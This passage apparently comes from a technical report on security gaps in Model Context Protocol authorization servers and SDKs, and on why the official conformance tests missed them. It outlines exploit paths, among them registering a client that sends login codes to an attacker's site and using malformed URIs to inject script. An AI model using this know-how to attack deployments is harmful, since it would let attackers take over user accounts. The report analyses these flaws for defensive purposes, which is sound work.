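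The table gives the number of servers with each type of flaw and the component that should normally prevent it. The last column is inferred from the study's descriptions.

| Flaw | Servers | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 | Authorization server |
| Server accepts logins with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 | Authorization server |
| Approval page doesn't show where the login code will go | 72 | Authorization server |
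| Login request can use an unregistered return address | 28 | Authorization server |
| Server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | Authorization server |
| PKCE protects the MCP login but not the onward login to another service | 12 | MCP server |
| An attacker can alter the return address during an onward login | 7 | MCP server |
| A login code works more than once | 6 | Authorization server |
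| The value that protects a login from forgery is missing or predictable | 3 | Unclear |

These figures add up to 335, not 325, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference. By this count, 313 flaws, or 93%, concern the authorization server. Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1 securely, but its specification doesn't cover the details of how they work. An SDK that includes code for running an authorization server could be responsible for some of the flaws, but the study doesn't show how many because it doesn't identify the software behind each server.

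The 19 flaws in onward logins occur when an MCP server logs in to another company's service on the user's behalf. They relate more closely to SDKs, but that login usually depends on the application's own code. None of the nine types of flaw is a missing audience check or a session open to the wrong user, so the study provides no estimate of how common those are.

The finding that every server had a flaw largely reflects how the researchers chose the sample. They tested only servers with dynamic registration, and the most common flaw was letting anyone register a client with any return address. An attacker can exploit this by registering a client that returns login codes to the attacker's site, then persuading a user to open a link and approve the login. Seven of the nine CVE numbers that came out of the study are for this flaw. Even without counting it, at least 102 of the 119 servers (86%)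 had a flaw, because they either mishandled PKCE or didn't show users where the code would go. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, according to WorkOS, so the most common flaw should gradually become rarer.

### Whether anyone has used these flaws

The advisories for the audience, session and reply flaws contain no reports of real attacks, and neither does KIberblick's account of the October advisories. Zhou and colleagues deliberately stopped before taking over anyone's account. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* counts six public exploit demonstrations for the first reply leak, but CVELogic's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) gives the leak a score of 0.03% on EPSS, a statistical forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

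These attacks would be hard to notice. When the expense server accepts a token meant for the file service, its log shows a valid login by a real accountant, and the only sign of trouble is the `aud` field that the server didn't check. The reply leak can happen without an attacker, and Alice would probably see only a request that never finished.

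## Why official tests passed SDKs that had gaps, November 2026

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* page listed the official Python and TypeScript SDKs in Tier 1, the highest of three grades. A Tier 1 SDK must pass every official conformance test that applies to it. When Sun and colleagues ran the official server tests on one version of each SDK, both passed all 42 applicable checks. Their own tool, MCPGuard, found 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK.

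The official tests worked as designed. They came from a checklist of features. Most of the server tests check that a feature works, which shows little about whether an SDK rejects messages it should reject.

### A checklist of features

The project created a repository for its tests in July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Conformance Tests for MCP*. At the time, developers had no standard way to find out which features each SDK supported. On 29 October, *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed grading the SDKs to solve this.

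Full conformance testing would take time to build, so the proposal was to start with a simplified version. The maintainers of each SDK would write an example server with a specified set of tools, such as `say_hello`, which returns a short text. A test client would connect to the server, call the tools, fetch a prompt and receive notifications to check "if SDK has a full set of features". Servers came first because most developers who use the SDKs write servers.

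The first release of the tests followed on 11 November, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance* (2025). Harper and Weinberger had hoped to assign tiers before that month's revision of the specification, but the project published the tiers on 23 February 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*.

The table combines the main requirements in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* with the July list of SDKs.

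| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the revision's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| SDKs in July 2026 | TypeScript, Python, C#, Go | Java, Rust | Swift, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin |

The pass rate excludes tests marked as pending or skipped, tests of experimental features, and tests whose correctness someone has formally disputed. Each exclusion is reasonable, but an SDK can score 100% without passing any of the excluded tests.

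### What the suite tests

According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, the test suite tests a server by connecting to it as a client, sending requests and checking the responses. It tests a client by starting a test server, running the client against it and recording the messages. In both cases the suite tests the SDK together with an example program. If the example turns on a protection that the SDK leaves off by default, the test can pass even though many real applications lack it.

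alexhancock's public issue *Conformance Testing* lists the results of the Rust SDK's first run. The server part had 30 scenarios containing 40 checks, and the Rust server failed seven of the checks. Most of the scenarios are ordinary requests, such as listing the tools, calling one that returns audio, or reading a text resource. Judging by the names, only `dns-rebinding-protection` is clearly a negative test. The Rust server failed one of that test's two checks, so the suite did catch a missing safeguard when it had a test for one.

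The client tests cover login much more than the server tests do, with 20 of the 24 client scenarios devoted to it. The Rust client failed a check in `auth/resource-mismatch`, which seems to test what a client does when a server's login details name the wrong service. Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, lists simulated attacks among the suite's benefits in the description of an April talk (Carleton, 2026, *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*).

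An SDK can do well on one half of the suite and badly on the other. In an August 2026 audit, the PHP SDK passed all 67 of its server tests but only 10 of its 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. It failed 38 of the 39 login scenarios that counted towards the score. Its maintainers had already listed these in a file of expected failures, which lets automatic builds succeed but doesn't raise the score.

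The PHP SDK also had the most flagged omissions in the March count by Yang and colleagues, more than 200 of 275 clauses. The SDK may have improved by August, and the tests covered newer revisions. Even so, an SDK can get a perfect server score and still have large gaps elsewhere.

The tiers are still informative. The ten SDKs fall into the same three groups when ranked by the March count of flagged omissions. Each Tier 1 SDK had 80 to 98, the two Tier 2 SDKs had 106 and 116, and the Tier 3 SDKs had 147 to 211. The tiers also take account of documentation and maintenance, so the match may only mean that well-staffed teams do better at everything. The tiers can help a developer choose between Go and PHP, but a Tier 1 rating does not mean that an SDK implements the whole specification. Even the four best SDKs were missing an estimated 70 to 101 clauses each.

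### Tests for new rules, and an invitation

The maintainers knew about this problem. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs*, the 2026 rule that requires a test for each protocol change, warns that an SDK could be "100% compliant" while missing major features if the test suite fell behind the specification.

Under the rule, a proposal that changes observable behaviour needs a file listing every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT it contains, each with the check that covers it or the reason there is none. An SDK that fails a check for a SHOULD gets only a warning. The July 2026 revision was the first to require such tests, according to Carleton (2026).

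The rule exempts security recommendations about hardening an implementation. It also isn't retroactive, so it doesn't require tests for the older constraints that MCPGuard checked.

Outside researchers could help fill in the older tests. When Yang and colleagues reported omissions, a maintainer replied that many matched an open proposal on conformance testing and invited the researchers to contribute "runnable tests that demonstrate the compliance failure".

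Yang and colleagues say their tool is being integrated into that effort, but in the replies they quote, the maintainers said they first wanted to formalize the process and hold a vote. The tool also produces its verdicts by reading code, so someone would have to turn each verdict into a test. The 2026 rule doesn't mention the tool.

### How MCPGuard finds a missing constraint

Sun and colleagues tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against the November 2025 revision. MCPGuard has one track for the machine-readable schema and another for the written rules.

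The schema track finds candidates without a language model. The schema has 120 named object types and 254 explicit constraints on their fields. MCPGuard extracts these constraints, then inspects the SDK's Pydantic or Zod types to see which constraints they enforce. A few hand-written rules prevent false alarms where an SDK represents the same thing differently from the schema. For example, an SDK may check a message's identifier once, in an outer wrapper, instead of in every message type.

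Any remaining mismatch is only a candidate gap until it is tested. MCPGuard builds an object that breaks only the mismatched constraint, perhaps by leaving out a required field or supplying a malformed address, and passes it to the SDK's real validator. If the validator accepts the object, the gap is confirmed.

Written rules are harder to compare with code, because one rule may depend on several functions and on earlier messages. MCPGuard handles them as follows:

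1. It collects sentences containing keywords such as MUST from the prose pages, 485 in all.
2. It takes search terms from each sentence and retrieves the complete functions that contain them, up to 4,000 characters in total.
3. It gives the rule and the functions to GPT-5.5 three times. If most of the answers report a missing check, the rule becomes a candidate.
4. An adjudication stage reopens the code around those functions and works out whether the duty falls on the client or the server, and whether it belongs to the SDK at all.
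5. Where possible, a language model writes a small program that opens a real session and attempts the forbidden action.

(Sun and colleagues also require the three answers to agree at a rate of at least 0.6. With yes-or-no answers this adds nothing, since a majority of three is already 0.67.)

The adjudication stage marks each candidate as confirmed, rejected or unverified. This stage exposed the false alarm about requests before the opening handshake.

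If the search in the second step finds no code, MCPGuard skips the rule. This happened with 136 of the 485 rules in Python and 146 in TypeScript. Some of these rules probably apply to parties other than the SDK, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the SDKs may not implement others. The method can therefore miss requirements for which an SDK has no code at all. Skipping these rules avoids false alarms, but it means that the counts of 13 and 19 are minimums.

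### Twenty-five distinct gaps

The paper's total of 32 gaps counts seven of them twice because they occur in both SDKs. Maintainers have 32 repairs to make, covering 25 different constraints.

| Missing constraint | Python | TypeScript | In both | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field must be present | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Numeric range | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Format of an address (URI) | 3 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
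| Format of an address template | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Validation before an action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits set by declared capabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorization rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 7 | 25 |

The first five rows come from the schema and account for 22 of the 25. Most differences between the SDKs come from how their developers translated the schema. The Python SDK uses a dedicated address type for many fields that the TypeScript SDK treats as plain text, but it drops the numeric ranges and encodings that the TypeScript SDK enforces.

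MCPGuard reproduced all 27 schema findings by running the validators. The five findings from written rules have somewhat weaker support, because Sun and colleagues confirmed them by reading the full source and ran protocol tests only "where available". They say the SDK developers reproduced and confirmed the reported findings. Sun and colleagues are withholding most details until the developers fix the gaps, so outsiders can't yet assess each one.

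### Why the other tests saw nothing

The official suite ran 30 scenarios against each SDK's reference server. Sun and colleagues also tried an independent suite from Yaw Labs, which graded the Python SDK 96 and the TypeScript SDK 94. Both SDKs passed all of its required checks, and neither suite exposed any of the 32 findings.

The mandatory scenarios in both suites mainly used valid input, which can't show whether an SDK checks for invalid input. For example, if a test client identifies itself with a valid website address, an SDK accepts the message and sends the same reply whether or not it validates addresses. The suite can detect the missing check only by sending an invalid address.

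Even a tester who tries to send an invalid address may fail, because a test client built on an official SDK can block the address before sending it. So Sun and colleagues sent raw messages.

Tests written inside the application can't detect a missing field once a default value has filled it in. To find the fault, the tester has to send a message without the field and check that an error comes back. This doesn't work for notifications, because the receiver must not reply even to invalid ones.

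When a finished server fails a test, its developer still has to work out why. The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports a debugging tool built on the official suite, says teams often can't tell whether a failure comes from their own bug, an outdated assumption or a problem in the client. It also warns of hidden gaps in SDKs, especially soon after a new revision.

The suite's purpose may matter as much as any of these technical obstacles. Carleton describes it as a way of making SDKs "compatible with each other", and an SDK that accepts forbidden input remains compatible with every correct client. Thomson and Schinazi warn that leniency causes problems later, once other programs depend on it. The suite's 42 checks could also cover only a small part of the 254 schema constraints and 485 written rules, even if every check used forbidden input.

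The comparison is itself limited because Sun and colleagues ran the official suite only against servers, although its client half has many login tests and at least some negative ones. The server tests missed every gap, but the client tests might have caught one or two, perhaps including the missing authorization rule in TypeScript.

### Thirty-two public servers

To find out whether the gaps reach real deployments, Sun and colleagues sent malformed values to 32 public MCP servers written in TypeScript. The operators included Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Each server received one request for each of three tests:

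| Malformed value | Accepted | Rejected | Searched for, not found | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website address in the handshake | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Icon address in the handshake | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifier of a resource to read | 1 | 15 | 5 | 11 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that gaps in an SDK spread systematically to the applications built on it. The result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A client's website and icon are descriptive details that a server may never use, so a server with no connection to the official SDK might accept them too. Sun and colleagues report the servers' programming language but not which SDK or version each one used. They could have included a control by sending a malformed handshake field that the TypeScript SDK is known to reject. If the servers had rejected that field but accepted the two addresses, the SDK would have been a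 much more convincing explanation.

The resource test is a better guide to harm, because a server has to use the identifier. Of the 21 servers that offered resource reading, 15 (71%) rejected the malformed identifier. Another five looked for a resource with that name and found none, which is probably harmless in most applications. Only one accepted the request. In most of these servers, either the developer's own code or a library made up for the gap in the SDK where the value mattered. The handshake results alone would have made these servers look much worse.

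This was also an endpoint test, and it found two of the gaps. The official suite could find them too if it added a few malformed values, but a failure would still not show whether the fault was in the SDK.

### What a malformed address can do

More than half of the 25 distinct gaps concern the syntax of addresses, and fixing them would not stop attacks that use valid addresses. The schema's URI format only requires an address to be well formed, and `javascript:alert(1)`, `file:///etc/passwd` and the address of a private machine on a company network can all meet that requirement. A client that opens or fetches whatever a server sends needs a list of permitted schemes and destinations.

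Syntax checks do have some security value. If an application inserts an icon's address into a web page without escaping it, an attacker could add a script by putting quotation marks and angle brackets in the address. A strict URI check would reject those characters. It would also reject a malformed address that a filter and an application might interpret differently, causing the filter to approve one destination and the application to contact another. Both attacks also require a mistake in the application or filter.

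The missing ranges, encodings and required fields seem similar. They can crash carelessly written code or produce odd results, but Sun and colleagues don't demonstrate an attack that uses them. The MCP project reserves its "critical" label for vulnerabilities that score at least 7.0 out of 10 and failures that prevent "basic MCP operations". Nothing published about the schema findings suggests they meet either standard.

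The three distinct gaps in written rules are harder to judge. One concerns capabilities. In the paper's example, a server sends a URL-mode question to a client that supports only forms. A malicious server could do that regardless of what its SDK enforced. The authorization gap in TypeScript is the most likely to matter. It could be the missing audience check that the maintainers disclosed in October, since version 1.29.0 had that flaw, but the paper doesn't identify the rule.

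### Why 32 and 1,270 can both be right

In the November results, only 5 of MCPGuard's 39 candidates from written rules (13%) survived adjudication. That rate is not a valid basis for cutting the March count from 1,270 flagged omissions to about 160, because the studies differ in almost everything that affects the totals.

| | Yang and colleagues, March | Sun and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|
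| SDKs | Ten | Python 1.26.0 and TypeScript 1.29.0 |
| Revision of MCP | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| Requirements examined | 275 clauses, including SHOULD and MAY | 254 schema constraints and 485 written rules; only mandatory rules count as gaps |
| If the search finds no relevant code | Search again, then read the whole codebase | Skip the rule |
| Checking | Experts reviewed a sample of verdicts | Adjudication of every candidate |
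| Python result | 93 flagged | 13 confirmed |
| TypeScript result | 82 flagged | 19 confirmed |

For the two SDKs that both studies cover, Yang and colleagues report 175 flags and MCPGuard has 32 confirmed findings. These figures still mostly measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked for actions that the specification calls for under certain conditions, while 27 of the 32 findings concern schema constraints, such as a numeric range. The closest comparison is between the 175 flags and MCPGuard's other five confirmed findings, which came from written rules.

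The March tool's candidates were also more reliable than MCPGuard's. MCPGuard's model judged each rule from at most 4,000 characters of code, so it often missed checks elsewhere in the code, whereas the March tool could keep searching. Experts confirmed 28 of the 40 flags (70%) sampled from the March tool's Python and TypeScript results. For MCPGuard's 39 candidates from written rules, the 95% confidence interval for the share confirmed is about 6% to 27%, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

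Different standards of proof explain part of it. The March reviewers had to decide whether the SDK implemented a clause, which is fairly easy when a clause recommends sending a notice and no code sends it. Sun and colleagues needed evidence that the SDK itself failed to enforce a mandatory rule, and they tried to confirm this by running the SDK. Some of the 51 candidates they removed across both tracks may be real gaps, because they also removed candidates when the evidence was inconclusive.

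Candidates from the schema were confirmed much more often, in 27 of 44 cases. The rate was 16 of 18 in TypeScript and 11 of 26 in Python, and Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even an exact comparison of schema and types produced many false alarms, which is a good reason to run the validator before reporting anything.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues don't estimate how many omissions their tool, MCPGuard, missed. It missed at least one serious flaw. MCPGuard reported no authorization gaps in Python SDK 1.26.0, but that version didn't check the issuer named in an authorization server's address list, the flaw the maintainers fixed in September. The requirement to check the issuer comes from RFC 8414, and MCPGuard took its rules from MCP's own pages.
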